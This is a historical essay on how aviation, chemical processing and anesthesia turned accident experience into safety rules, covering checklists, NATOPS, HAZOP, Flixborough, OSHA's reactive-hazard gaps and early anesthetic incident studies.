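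Until 1949, anyone who wanted a private pilot's license in the United States had to spin the airplane two turns in each direction and stop within 10 degrees of a chosen heading. The Civil Aeronautics Administration's *Primary and Commercial Pilot Training Curriculum Requirements for Approved Airman Agencies* (1949) dropped spins from the private and commercial flight tests and kept them only for future instructors. The agency, which later became part of the FAA, urged schools to spend the time on stalls instead, so that students would recognize an approaching stall.

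At the time, more pilots were dying in practice spins than in accidental ones, according to *To spin or not to spin*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). Officials also hoped that manufacturers would build airplanes that resisted spinning. Flight schools had a commercial reason to welcome the change, since the postwar boom in students was ending and spins scared customers away (AOPA's *The spin training debate rages on 65 years later*).

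Accident figures seem to support the decision. Stalls and spins accounted for 48 percent of fatal accidents in private and other light aviation in 1945–48, 22 percent in 1967–69 and 12 percent in 1972–79, according to AOPA's *Teaching The Stall/Spin Safely*. But these are shares of all fatal accidents, so they also depend on how many fatal accidents had other causes.

Airplanes had changed too. In a 1996 analysis described in AOPA's *Out of the Pattern*, Brent Silver found that stalls and spins still caused 42 percent of fatal accidents in airplanes designed before 1949. If the change in training explained most of the improvement, the figure for these older airplanes should have fallen much further. Silver's result suggests that better design explains much of the improvement, though it is not conclusive, because people may fly old airplanes differently. Stall and spin accidents also kept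 falling long after the rule changed, from 1,261 in 1967–69 to 723 in 1974–76, according to AOPA.

Federal agencies disagreed about whether pilot training should include spins. An FAA-funded study in 1976 found that extra training in stalls, deliberate spins or both tended to reduce accidental stalls and spins. The FAA used it to justify teaching pilots how to avoid them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cited the same study in its *Safety Recommendation(s)* (1978) when it asked for a program that included full spins. At congressional hearings in 1980, 13 witnesses wanted mandatory spin training. Apart from the FAA's arguments about altitude, the main objections came from three witnesses, one from the FAA and two from industry groups. The congressional committee sided with the 13, but the FAA refused to require the training.

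The FAA's strongest argument is about altitude. Its opponents reply that a trained pilot might stop a spin in the first quarter-turn, before losing much height. We cannot tell from the accident totals whether they are right.

### Licenses, inspections and measured handling

For more than 20 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, American civilians did not need a federal license to fly, so the federal government could not change what every new pilot learned.

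The Post Office flew the mail with its own pilots from 1918 to 1927, and more than 30 of them died. They often flew in open cockpits, finding their way by landmarks, and managers pressed them to fly in bad weather. The Post Office gradually improved its safety record with better maintenance, lighted airways and weather reports, but it had no authority over anyone else's flying.

Congress created that authority in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which much of the aviation industry had asked for. The Department of Commerce could now license pilots, inspect and certify aircraft, and write traffic rules. It also had to investigate civil accidents and publish their causes, so the government could pool cases from many operators and act on what it learned. But officials lacked criteria for some of what they wanted to regulate, including whether an airplane handled well, just as steamboat inspectors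 had lacked criteria under the law of 1838.

Pilots could say that one airplane felt steady and another treacherous, but designers needed something more specific to build to. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, described how researchers solved this problem. In 1919 engineers at what is now NASA's Langley Research Center began measuring how far a pilot had to move the stick, and with how much force, at different speeds.

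Researchers took more than 20 years to find out which measurements mattered. Theorists had long studied a slow oscillation in which an airplane alternately climbs and dives. In the 1930s the Langley engineer Hartley Soulé measured it in eight airplanes and found that it had little to do with how pilots rated the airplanes' handling. By the early 1940s his colleague Robert Gilruth had settled on quantities that pilots cared about and instruments could record. One was stick force per g, the extra pull needed for each additional g of acceleration in a turn or pull-up. Gilruth recommended less than 6 pounds per g for fighters and less than 50 for heavy bombers. A pilot tires if the force is too high and can accidentally overstress the airplane if it is too low.

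The result was a set of concrete goal rules, which let a manufacturer shape the tail however it liked, provided the airplane passed the test. In terms of Bohn's scale, engineers first had to learn which variables existed and how to measure them. A specification written in 1919 would probably have set a limit on the wrong variable.

### The Model 299 and the checklist

On October 30, 1935, the Army tested Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, at Wright Field in Ohio. It had four engines, retractable landing gear and adjustable propellers, and was the favorite to win a large contract. The airplane climbed too steeply after takeoff, stalled at about 300 feet, crashed and burned. The pilot, Major Ployer Hill, and Boeing's chief test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries.

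Hill had taken off with the elevator locked. On the ground, a lock kept wind from slamming the tail surfaces about, and the crew had to release it from the cockpit before flight. In one position, the lock let the pilots get into their seats and begin a normal takeoff run, so they had no obvious sign that anything was wrong. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) reports that the investigating board thought hardly any pilot would have discovered the mistake in time. Donald Putt, the co-pilot, later recalled that "for some reason we were in a hurry" (Schultz (2012), in *Where did checklists come from?*).

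Investigators could identify the cause from this one crash because the tail survived the fire with the lock in it and witnesses had watched the whole flight. The remedy was obviously to check that the controls were free before takeoff, but pilots had to remember to do it along with everything else a complicated airplane required. Hill was flying the Model 299 for the first time, but he was an experienced test pilot and Tower was standing behind him to give advice, and they still took off with the lock in place.

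Army airmen wrote checklists for use at takeoff, in flight, before landing and after landing. Earlier aviators had also used written reminders. In 1911 Benjamin Foulois, an Army aviator, ordered a pilot and a mechanic to separately inspect each airplane before every flight, and in 1918 a British squadron commander wrote a list of engine checks for the Bristol Fighter. Pilots were supposed to memorize those earlier instructions, but the new lists stayed in the cockpit. The 1937 B-17 manual had three checklists with 30 items in all, and the 1943 version had nine with 72 steps.

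The same kind of accident killed General Walther Wever, a commander of the German air force, the Luftwaffe, in 1936, when he took off without removing the locks on his airplane's controls. The Luftwaffe did not adopt checklists, and a German officer crashed the same way in 1942. Designers could also have addressed the problem by making it impossible to open the throttles while the controls were locked. A checklist was cheaper and covered dozens of other items, but it depended on someone using it.

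Airline crews do not always use checklists as intended. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports on 60 flights that Berman observed from the cockpit. He recorded 899 deviations from prescribed practice, including 194 in the use of checklists. Pilots sometimes answered that an item was set without looking at it. Crews caught or discussed only 18 percent of the deviations. However, each flight offers many chances for error, and crews probably erred on well under 1 percent of them. Most of the deviations had no visible consequence.

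### Flying by the book

The checklist was one part of a larger change that Bohn (2013), in *Not Flying by the Book*, calls Standard Procedure Flying. It combined three things:

- standard procedures, which spelled out the steps of a task such as starting the engines, and their order;
- checklists, which pilots used to confirm the critical steps before dangerous parts of a flight;
- quantitative control, meaning tables and formulas for speed, engine settings and fuel.

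Before this, air forces generally assumed that a good pilot could fly any airplane after an hour or so of instruction. Manuals described the controls, or how to assemble the machine, but not how to fly it.

Bohn compared how several air forces took up the new method. They had similar aircraft and had shared ideas freely until the mid-1930s, so he treated their histories as a natural experiment.

| Air force | What its pilots used during the Second World War | Full adoption |
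|---|---|---|
| US Army bombers over Germany | Checklists and procedures | 1944 |
| US Army bombers over Japan | Checklists, procedures and heavy use of calculation | 1945 |
| US Army fighters | Checklists only | Late 1940s |
| US Navy | Checklists | Late 1960s |
| Royal Air Force | Memorized checks | Probably the 1960s |
| Luftwaffe | None of the three | Late 1950s |

The study is a July 2013 draft with one section marked incomplete. Its comparison is historical, so air forces were not randomly assigned to use checklists, and they also differed in training, missions, losses and fuel. Bohn relies heavily on official manuals, which show how pilots were supposed to fly, and on memoirs, which only survivors could write. He acknowledges that cultural explanations are hard to prove.

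### Why the best pilots objected

Expert pilots had good reasons to think they did not need the new method. They had fewer accidents than novices even in routine flying, and in a dogfight they could beat a pilot who followed written procedures. A fighter pilot with an enemy in sight had to respond to situations nobody could list in advance, and do so faster than anyone could read. In Perrow's terms, combat produced many exceptions, and they were hard to analyze.

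Bohn argues that procedures helped with the other 99 percent of flying, such as takeoffs, landings and long cruises. They helped new pilots most, and air forces were training thousands of them. But novices copied the experts, and the experts thought checklists were beneath them. Commanders also gave pilots inconsistent messages. Richard Bong, who later shot down more aircraft than any other American, once flew a fighter down San Francisco's Market Street. His general tore up the report against him because he wanted pilots with that kind of nerve.

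Bomber crews had less room for personal style. Hundreds of aircraft took off at 30-second intervals, climbed through cloud and met at a set time and place. To avoid collisions, every pilot had to hold the same speed, heading and rate of climb. General Curtis LeMay and other commanders imposed this new method despite the crews' objections.

Discipline may have reduced losses in the 100th Bomb Group, an American unit based in England, but its effect is hard to measure. The group's first leaders were popular daredevils, and on one mission in 1943 it lost 12 of its 13 aircraft. A new commander replaced most of the surviving leaders and made crews practice whenever they were not in combat. After that, according to the navigator Harry Crosby, the group's losses were no longer higher than those of other groups. But American bombers also got fighter escorts all the way to their targets in early 1944,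 which could explain some of the improvement, and Crosby's admiration for the new regime may have influenced his account.

The figures from the Pacific have a similar weakness. In late 1944, only 24 of 110 B-29 bombers sent against Tokyo hit the main target. In March 1945, 325 of 334 reached it, in a fire raid that may have killed 100,000 civilians. LeMay had pushed crews to calculate their fuel and engine settings carefully, but he had also switched from high-altitude daytime attacks on individual factories to lower night attacks on whole city districts. Better procedures probably helped more bombers reach the target, but we can't tell from these two raids how much.

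Another difficulty is that most of the fall in accident rates came before the rules that people now remember, as with steamboat boilers. In the US Army's air arm, the rate fell from 467 accidents per 100,000 flying hours in 1924 to 51 in 1940, when checklists were still new. It rose to 74 in 1942, as large numbers of novices joined, and fell to 42 by 1945.

### The Luftwaffe

German pilots flew without checklists and with few written procedures throughout the war, even though American checklists were not secret. *Life* magazine had printed an article about the B-17's checklist in 1942, and the Germans could find copies in bombers they shot down. A few short procedures appeared in the manual for a prototype fighter in January 1945, too late to matter.

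The Luftwaffe promoted fighter pilots largely by how many aircraft they shot down. This put individualists in charge of units, and many of them neglected to train newcomers or keep order. Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander-in-chief, boasted about his own crashes in the First World War. A field marshal complained that 20 percent of aircraft were damaged or destroyed just moving between bases in the fall of 1942.

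Bohn estimates that new German pilots eventually averaged far more than one accident a year. Procedures could have saved some of them, since a novice in a Messerschmitt 109 had to remember the landing gear, propeller, flaps and trim with no instructor on board. But Germany was also losing experienced pilots faster than it could replace them, and it cut training short to fill the gaps. In the first half of 1943, it lost about 60 percent of the fighter pilots it had at the start of the year. Nobody knows how many new pilots would have survived with the same poor training and a good checklist, and Bohn does not think checklists would have changed the outcome of the air war.

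In 1956 the German pilot Günther Rall, who had shot down 275 aircraft, went to the United States to learn to fly jets for West Germany's new air force. There he carried a checklist for the first time. He found the system rigid and stupid at first, but came to think that a pilot who knew the procedures could hardly go wrong, even under great stress.

### The US Navy and NATOPS

The US Navy had good manuals by 1944, with procedures, checklists and tables, but its pilots often ignored them. Bohn suggests success made change seem unnecessary. At the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Navy had won through courage, improvisation and a good deal of luck, despite badly coordinated attacks. Naval tradition also gave individual officers wide discretion.

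Jets made this way of flying far more dangerous. They were faster, ran out of fuel sooner and left less room for sloppy technique. In 1953 the Navy had 51.2 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, and 423 of its aviators died. The next year the rate was 54, and 535 died. The F-8 Crusader, a fighter that entered service in 1957, had 243.9 accidents per 100,000 hours that year, or about one every 410 hours.

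Around 1961 the Navy introduced Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization (NATOPS). Pilots who flew each aircraft in the fleet wrote its manual and had to agree on the best way to perform every task. When they disagreed, for example about using speed brakes on landing, the Navy tested the alternatives. Within a year it had issued manuals for 47 aircraft types. The manual for the A-4 attack jet grew from 165 pages in 1962 to 586 in 1970, and every pilot had to pass a yearly check on the material.

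Some officers feared that pilots would lose the ability to think for themselves. NATOPS partly addressed this fear by making the rules easy to change. A commander could depart from a procedure to test a better one and then propose it to the fleet, and regular conferences revised the manuals. By 1978, only 50 of the 145 pages in the pocket checklist for one training aircraft were unchanged from the 1972 edition. Accidents prompted many of these revisions, so the manuals also grew in the way Hale and colleagues describe.

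The Navy's accident rate fell. In the 1990s, the Navy had roughly two or three accidents of the most serious class per 100,000 flight hours. The fall since the 1950s was smaller than the figures suggest, because the older ones include less serious accidents. In 1953, 23 percent of the Navy's aircraft were in an accident, but only about 5 percent were destroyed.

Several other changes helped. The Navy adopted angled flight decks, a British invention that let a pilot who missed a landing fly off again without hitting the aircraft parked ahead. In 1958 it set up replacement air groups, units that taught pilots to fly a particular aircraft before they joined a squadron. In 1959, 4 percent of A-4 pilots who had trained in these units had accidents with pilot-related causes, compared with 11 percent of those who had trained the old way. NATOPS did not exist yet, so it could not have caused this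 difference, though the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

Aircraft improved as well. Robert Rubel, a retired Navy captain quoted by Bohn, argues that the Navy did not complete its move to jets until 1988, when its accident rate matched the Air Force's. He gives much of the credit to the F/A-18 fighter, introduced in 1983, which solved the engine and handling problems of earlier jets. The delay suggests that NATOPS was not enough by itself to bring the Navy's accident rate down to the Air Force's.

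The Navy also began introducing new fighters less often, with 22 types between 1945 and 1959 but only five in the next half century. In the early 1950s, it was often replacing a jet before anyone had worked out the best way to fly it, but pilots in the 1960s could expect a manual to stay useful for years.

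## How chemical processing made the search for hazards a procedure

The US Navy could write one manual for every A-4 because the aircraft were so similar. Chemical plants differ in their products, materials, temperatures and pressures, and a company may build only one plant of a given design. A list of required actions based on experience at one plant may not fit another.

Experience is a good guide at a plant that stays the same. Trevor Kletz, a chemist who became a leading safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), once managed a plant that had been making iso-octane for 12 years. Flavell-While writes in *Trevor Kletz* that everything that could go wrong there had gone wrong before, so the foremen knew what to do even without up-to-date instructions. But in the 1960s ICI was building new plants on a much larger scale, and some went badly. Crawley recalls in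 *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018) that one took about three years to reach full capacity and that ICI abandoned another within six months of startup.

The court of inquiry into a 1974 explosion at Flixborough, in the east of England, found that new processes and larger plants can reduce the benefit of experience, and that they create problems that differ in kind as well as size (Department of Employment, *The Flixborough disaster*, 1975). The court also warned that a measure suitable for one plant might be unsuitable for another. The hazards were therefore too varied, and changed too quickly, to list.

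So chemical engineers wrote a procedure for finding hazards, and left the choice of remedy to the people at each plant.

### The first hazard and operability study

In 1964 ICI was designing a plant to make phenol. Ken Gee, a production manager, decided to check the design with critical examination, a technique ICI had been using to question management decisions. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), a team of three met three days a week for four months to work out how the process could depart from its design and what would happen if it did. They found many hazards and operating problems that they would otherwise have missed.

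ICI already had ways of reviewing designs, but ASEMS's *HAZOP*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, reports that the company found the quality of these reviews depended too heavily on who took part. Over the next few years, ICI staff developed Gee's approach into the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. They tried the full method on a boiler plant in 1968, and the British chemical industry's trade association published a guide to it in 1977.

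### How a study works

A HAZOP team brings together people who know the plant from different angles, such as its designers and operators. A facilitator leads them through the drawings in a fixed order:

1. Divide the plant into nodes, which are sections small enough to discuss, such as one pipe or one vessel.
2. State the design intention of a node, meaning what is supposed to happen there.
3. Take a parameter, such as flow or temperature, and combine it with a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" or "as well as". Each sensible combination names a deviation from the intention.
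4. List what could cause the deviation.
5. Work out the consequences, and note any safeguards the plant already has.
6. If the safeguards are too weak, record an action and who is responsible for it.

The team then moves on to the next guide word, the next parameter and eventually the next node.

In an imaginary reactor, operators slowly feed one liquid into another. The liquids react and give off heat, and cold water flowing through a jacket around the vessel holds the mixture at 80°C. Above 120°C, the mixture decomposes and releases gas. The node is the cooling-water line, and the design intention is for it to supply enough water to hold the mixture at 80°C throughout the reaction.

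| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The supply valve sticks shut | The mixture overheats and decomposes, and the vessel may burst | High-temperature alarm | Add a backup water supply and a device that stops the feed automatically |
| Less flow | Mineral scale narrows the pipe | The temperature creeps up, and operators may not notice until late | High-temperature alarm | Fit a flow meter and inspect the jacket regularly |
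| More flow | The control valve sticks open | The mixture cools and the reaction slows, so unreacted liquid builds up and may later react all at once | None | Stop the feed if the temperature falls too low |
| Water as well as the two liquids in the vessel | The vessel wall corrodes through | Unknown | None | Test how the mixture reacts with water |

The first row is urgent because a hotter mixture reacts faster, and the cooling may not keep up. As a rule of thumb, many reactions double in speed with each rise of 10°C, while the heat that a jacket removes grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the water. A runaway reaction begins when the mixture produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it, because each further degree then widens the gap.

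People tend to overlook problems like the one in the third row, because extra cooling sounds safe. In the fourth row, the team has found a question that nobody in the room can answer. Because the team found it at the design stage, the company can answer it with a laboratory test.

HAZOP is a process rule. Its guide words are the same everywhere, but the actions in the last column apply only to this reactor. HAZOP suits work with what Perrow would call many but analyzable exceptions.

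### How much still depends on the team

ICI wanted a method that depended less on the people using it, but it only partly succeeded. Crawley describes how companies used HAZOP badly in the 1980s. Many study leaders had only a few days' experience of the method, and some simply read out one combination of words after another. Teams applied every guide word to every parameter, including combinations that made no sense. They also missed hazards because they treated batch processes like continuous ones, although the design intention of a batch process changes at each step. Some companies never followed up the recorded actions. Crawley writes that even a good team can tire within about five minutes, and that the facilitator should then stop, even in the middle of a node.

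In 1984 a HAZOP of drilling on the Clyde oil platform showed that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a device that separates gas from drilling mud, so engineers made the seal deeper. The Deepwater Horizon rig used a standard separator, and gas blew out its seal during the 2010 disaster. Crawley thinks the Clyde findings could have reduced the damage there.

He also acknowledges that HAZOP can miss hazards. When a water tank on another platform collapsed, investigators rejected one explanation after another until they ran a HAZOP on the drawings. One guide word led a team member to realize that a little water trapped in the vent line could seal it and create a vacuum. Crawley doubts that a HAZOP before the accident would have found this.

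Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a more basic objection in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). HAZOP and other tools from its era assume that accidents come from failed components or deviations in operating conditions, but she argues that software can cause an accident while doing exactly what its designers intended. At a Shell plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, the control software had deliberate features that made a reaction harder for operators to control, and the plant exploded. Leveson proposes a method that treats safety as a problem of control, and says that scientific comparisons with the older tools are only beginning. She seems right about where HAZOP is weakest, but her criticism does not yet show that her method finds more hazards.

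There is little direct evidence of how many accidents HAZOP prevents. ICI's record during Kletz's 14 years as safety adviser is encouraging. Fatal accidents fell from 7 per 100 million working hours in 1968 to 2.5 in 1982, and those caused by the chemical process itself fell from 4 to almost none. But these are small numbers from one company, and ICI took many other safety measures in those years. Kletz set numerical safety targets, for example, and sent out a newsletter about past accidents that eventually reached several thousand readers.

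### Flixborough and the control of modifications

A HAZOP examines the plant on the drawings. If someone later changes the plant, the study may no longer apply.

Nypro's plant at Flixborough made a raw material for nylon. In one section, cyclohexane, a liquid much like gasoline, flowed through six reactors in a row at 155°C and almost nine times atmospheric pressure. In March 1974 staff found a crack about six feet long in the fifth reactor. Managers met the next day and decided to remove that reactor, connect the fourth directly to the sixth, and restart.

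They considered this a routine plumbing job. The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, so the fitters welded a pipe with two bends and attached it at each end to bellows, flexible sections that let pipework expand. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. Staff had checked that a straight pipe of that size would carry the flow and withstand the pressure, but nobody calculated what would happen to a bent one. At working pressure, a thrust of about 38 tonnes tended to buckle the pipe and pushed on the bellows, which were not designed for sideways forces.

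The pipe gave way after two months, on June 1, 1974, as the section was warming up after a repair. A huge cloud of cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaging more than 1,800 houses. It was a Saturday, and few people were at work.

Engineers already knew enough to prevent this. The bellows manufacturer's guide explained with diagrams why such an arrangement needed proper support. A British Standard called for a pressure test that would almost certainly have broken the pipe before anyone relied on it, but staff tested it only for leaks, at a lower pressure. Nobody consulted either document because nobody saw that the job was an engineering problem, so what Rasmussen would call the cue for applying the rules was missing. The post of works engineer was vacant, and the senior staff were chemical engineers.

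The court therefore recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant. It also wanted a competent person to inspect a pressure system after any significant modification. It proposed extending the British regulations on modified steam boilers to plants holding hazardous materials.

Companies now call this management of change. Someone who wants to alter a plant has to describe the change, mark it on the official drawings, and have it assessed by people with the right mix of skills, using a HAZOP if the change is complex. Someone with enough authority then approves it, and the company tracks any remaining work until it is finished. Temporary changes get an expiry date. The procedure makes the change itself a signal to stop and check, which Nypro's managers lacked, but people still have to work out the answers to the engineering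 questions.

However, people still have to notice that they are making a change. The reactor had cracked because staff had sprayed it with cooling water to deal with a small leak, and nitrates in the water attacked the steel. Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, says a management-of-change review might not have caught this, since it would have taken both a chemist who knew the water and an engineer who knew about corrosion. He also warns that people will try to get around a review that takes too long, and that many companies still do not apply the procedure consistently to changes in staff, such as the loss of a works engineer.

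Kletz drew another lesson from the explosion, which was so large because the inefficient process required the plant to hold a great deal of cyclohexane. He argued in 1978 that "what you don't have, can't leak" and urged designers to use smaller amounts or safer materials, which can remove a hazard so that it needs no procedure.

After the explosion, the first HAZOP course open to outsiders was fully booked. The British government also set up an expert committee to work out which kinds of site could cause a major disaster and how to control them.

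### Seveso, Bhopal and two ways to regulate

In 1976 a chemical reactor near Seveso, Italy, released dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, over the surrounding area. The European Community responded in 1982 with a directive on major accident hazards, now usually called the Seveso Directive. Britain put the directive into effect with regulations in 1984 and replaced those regulations in 1999.

Under the British regulations, the operator of a major hazardous site must submit a safety report, a form of safety case, showing that it understands the hazards of its process and is controlling them so that neither workers nor the public face undue risk. The regulator must examine the report and tell the operator its conclusions. The government can therefore regulate plants without knowing the right precautions for each one in advance, as long as it has staff who can tell a good argument from a bad one.

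The United States acted after a worse disaster. In 1984 a pesticide plant at Bhopal, in India, released about 40 metric tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, killing an estimated 2,000 people within a short time. Poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure had undermined the plant's many layers of protection, and some equipment, including a refrigeration system, was switched off. The next year, American chemical engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety to publish guidance. In 1990 Congress told two agencies to write rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with a similar rule to protect the public.

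OSHA's standard is mostly a set of process rules. It has 14 elements, and among other things companies have to

- collect information on the chemicals and equipment in a process;
- carry out a process hazard analysis, for which HAZOP is one accepted method;
- write operating procedures and train people to use them;
- manage changes;
- investigate serious incidents and near misses.

OSHA requires companies to write their own action rules, based on their own analysis. The British regulator requires companies to argue that their plants are safe, but OSHA does not. An inspector can more easily check that a company has done a hazard analysis than judge whether the analysis is good.

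OSHA's standard applies to processes with more than a set amount of any of 137 listed chemicals, or with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas. To cover chemicals that react violently, OSHA listed the 38 that had one of the two highest instability ratings in a 1975 publication of the National Fire Protection Association. Those ratings, which the association designed to help emergency crews, cover how unstable a chemical is by itself or with water, but not how it behaves when mixed with another chemical or heated in a particular process.

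The EPA faced the same problem and listed no chemicals for reactivity, saying it had too little technical information to set criteria. This avoided a badly chosen list but left reactive hazards outside the rule unless the chemicals were also toxic or flammable.

### How much the lists missed

The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not write regulations, tested these choices against past accidents. CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) counted 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people.

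| Did the incident involve chemicals the rule covered? | OSHA standard | EPA rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30 percent | 20 percent |
| No | 50 percent | 60 percent |
| Unclear | 20 percent | 20 percent |

Only 10 percent of the incidents involved chemicals with one of the two highest instability ratings. About 60 percent involved chemicals that had no rating or the lowest one, "no special hazard".

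In more than 90 percent of the incidents, CSB found that publicly available literature already described the hazard. It had some information about the causes of only a fifth of the incidents, or roughly 33. In over 60 percent of those, the company had done too little to identify or evaluate hazards, which is what a process hazard analysis is meant to do.

A 1995 explosion in Lodi, New Jersey, shows how the list failed. Workers at Napp Technologies were blending aluminum powder with sodium hydrosulfite when water got into the blender, probably because of a mechanical fault. The mixture heated and exploded, killing five people. The fire association had rated the two ingredients 1 and 2 on its scale of 0 to 4, so neither was on OSHA's list. Yet the company that had ordered the mixture rated it 3 on its safety data sheet.

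CSB's figures do not show whether the OSHA standard works at the plants it covers. Many of the incidents happened before 1992, and CSB classified them by whether the standard would have covered the chemicals. The figures also do not show that unlisted chemicals are riskier than listed ones, since nobody counted how many plants use each kind. CSB warned that its sources were too incomplete to show a trend. OSHA had 70 percent of the incidents in its own database but had not labeled any of them as reactive, so it could not have used the database to find the pattern.

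The study does support the narrower conclusion that a list of individual chemicals is a poor way to decide who must look for reactive hazards. Reactivity depends on temperature, quantities, impurities and whatever else is in the vessel. OSHA had adopted flexible rules for analyzing hazards, but it used a rigid list of individual chemicals to decide who had to follow them.

The list proved hard to replace. Six labor unions had petitioned OSHA for an emergency revision after the Napp explosion. Two industry associations replied that a broader standard would bring little benefit at great cost, much of it to small businesses. OSHA put the question on its agenda in 2001 and dropped it the same year. CSB suggested several alternatives, including a test based on how much heat a mixture releases, coverage based on each plant's own hazard analysis, and a safety case on the British model. The last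 two would cover more kinds of hazard, but they require experts at the company and a regulator able to judge their work.

### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a 12-person company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a gasoline additive. On December 19, 2007, its reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four employees, including one of the two owners, and injured 32 other people, most of whom worked at nearby businesses.

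The owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had never worked with reactive processes. The chemist developed the recipe from old patents and ran about 110 test batches in a one-liter glass reactor, which never needed cooling. According to CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), he reported that his tests never went above 380°F. When CSB tested the recipe, a second, much more violent reaction between the sodium and the solvent began above 390°F.

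The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, about 9,000 times as much as the glass one. If the two reactors were the same shape, each liter in the large one had about a twentieth as much wall to lose heat through, because a vessel's volume grows with the cube of its width but its surface only with the square. Cooling became essential, and it depended on city water with no backup. A stuck valve, a blocked pipe or a faulty temperature reading could each have stopped the cooling. A HAZOP team would list these causes under "no flow" and "less flow". A design consultant had told T2 that it needed a HAZOP, but CSB found no evidence that the company did one.

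T2 also had warnings from its own production. Three of the first ten batches got unexpectedly hot, and the reaction went out of control in one of them. The owners changed the recipe each time without isolating the cause, and after the eleventh batch they told investors that the process was a success. They later made the batches a third larger, with no recorded analysis of the change. The reactor exploded during batch 175. Even if the process had stayed the same, 174 batches without an explosion would have ruled out only a risk above about 1.7 percent per batch, by the rule of three.

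CSB found no published warning about the reactive hazards of this particular process, and patents usually describe how to make a chemical, not what can go wrong. Standard reference books did explain what causes runaway reactions, and free guidance explained how to test for them. But the owners had to know to look for this information, and few American chemical engineers learned to do so at university. In a 2006 survey of 180 chemical engineering departments, only 11 percent required students to study process safety. CSB addressed its recommendations to the bodies that shape and accredit chemical engineering courses.

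Neither the OSHA standard nor the EPA rule covered T2's process. T2 used none of the listed chemicals, and the mixture in the first step did not meet OSHA's definition of a flammable liquid. Coverage would have required T2 to do the hazard analysis its consultant had recommended, though a legal requirement might not have ensured that T2 did it. The law did require T2 to tell emergency planners about the toxic additive it was making, but T2 left the additive out of its reports, probably because the consultant who prepared them did not know about it.

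### After the study

Seven years after CSB's study, US regulators had made only modest changes. The EPA required companies to report reactive incidents, and OSHA had taken steps to raise awareness of them, but neither had fully carried out CSB's recommendations. European governments kept the safety report and revised the rules around it. The European Union adopted a third version of the Seveso Directive in 2012, and Britain introduced matching regulations in 2015.

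Runaway reactions have continued to kill American workers. One died in 2020 at Optima Belle, a West Virginia company that processes chemicals for other firms (Jasi, *CSB releases final report on fatal 2020 explosion at Optima Belle*). Two more died in November 2024 at a Givaudan plant in Louisville, Kentucky, that made caramel coloring for food. CSB's final report, published in May 2026, found that Givaudan had not recognized that such a reaction could happen and that the reactor's pressure relief system was not designed for one (Insurance Journal, *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says*, 2026). The material that decomposed was sugar (AIHA, *CSB*, 2026), which few people would think to list as a highly hazardous chemical.

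## How anesthesia turned incident studies into minimum standards

Chemical engineers had to search for hazards plant by plant because plants differ so much. Patients differ too, but every patient under general anesthesia needs oxygen, and a few minutes without it can damage the brain. Anesthesiologists could therefore write one short list of precautions for almost every operation, though they did not agree on one until the 1980s. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, by Islam and Auerbach, reports that until the 1960s anesthesiologists relied on a blood pressure cuff, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a stethoscope and their own vigilance.

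### Counting the deaths

Beecher and Todd's *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery* (1954) was by far the largest count of anesthetic deaths at the time. They reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 patients at ten university hospitals from 1948 to 1952 and judged the main cause of each. One patient in 75 died. The main cause was the underlying disease for one patient in 95 and anesthesia for one in 1,560, or about 384 people. They estimated that anesthesia caused 2.4 times as many deaths as polio in 1952, and they wanted people to treat it as a major public health problem.

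The rate depends heavily on their judgment, because anesthesia accounted for only about 5 percent of the deaths. If they had wrongly attributed 2 percent of the other deaths to something other than anesthesia, the true number of anesthetic deaths would have been about 40 percent higher than their count.

Beecher and Todd also presented evidence that muscle relaxants increased mortality. These drugs loosen the muscles so that a surgeon can work, but they also weaken or stop breathing, so the anesthetist has to breathe for the patient. Alarmed surgeons and anesthetists banned the drugs for a time, much as Congress had once considered outlawing high-pressure boilers. Cullen (1964), in *Halothane*, considered the reaction out of proportion to the hazard, since many other factors could have contributed to the deaths, but he had no doubt that people were misusing relaxants. The scare made them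 rethink their practice, and patients became safer because anesthetists used the same drugs better. Cullen also suspected that surgeons reconsidered the ban sooner because they found it inconvenient.

### Learning from errors that did no harm

Death counts could link a drug to danger, but they did little to help anesthetists work out what they were doing wrong. In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, a bioengineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, tried another method, critical incident analysis, which he adapted from the study of aviation accidents (Eichhorn, 2010, *The APSF at 25 Pioneering Success in Safety, But Challenges Remain*). Researchers had first used it with military pilots, according to *Critical Incidents during Anesthesia and Early Post-Anesthetic Period*. A critical incident is a preventable mishap that harmed a patient or could have.

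Cooper's team interviewed 47 anesthesiologists at one teaching hospital about mishaps they remembered. For the study published in 1978, the team collected 359 preventable incidents, sorted the details into 23 categories and used a computer to look for patterns. Beecher and Todd's earlier study had taken five years at ten hospitals to find about as many deaths.

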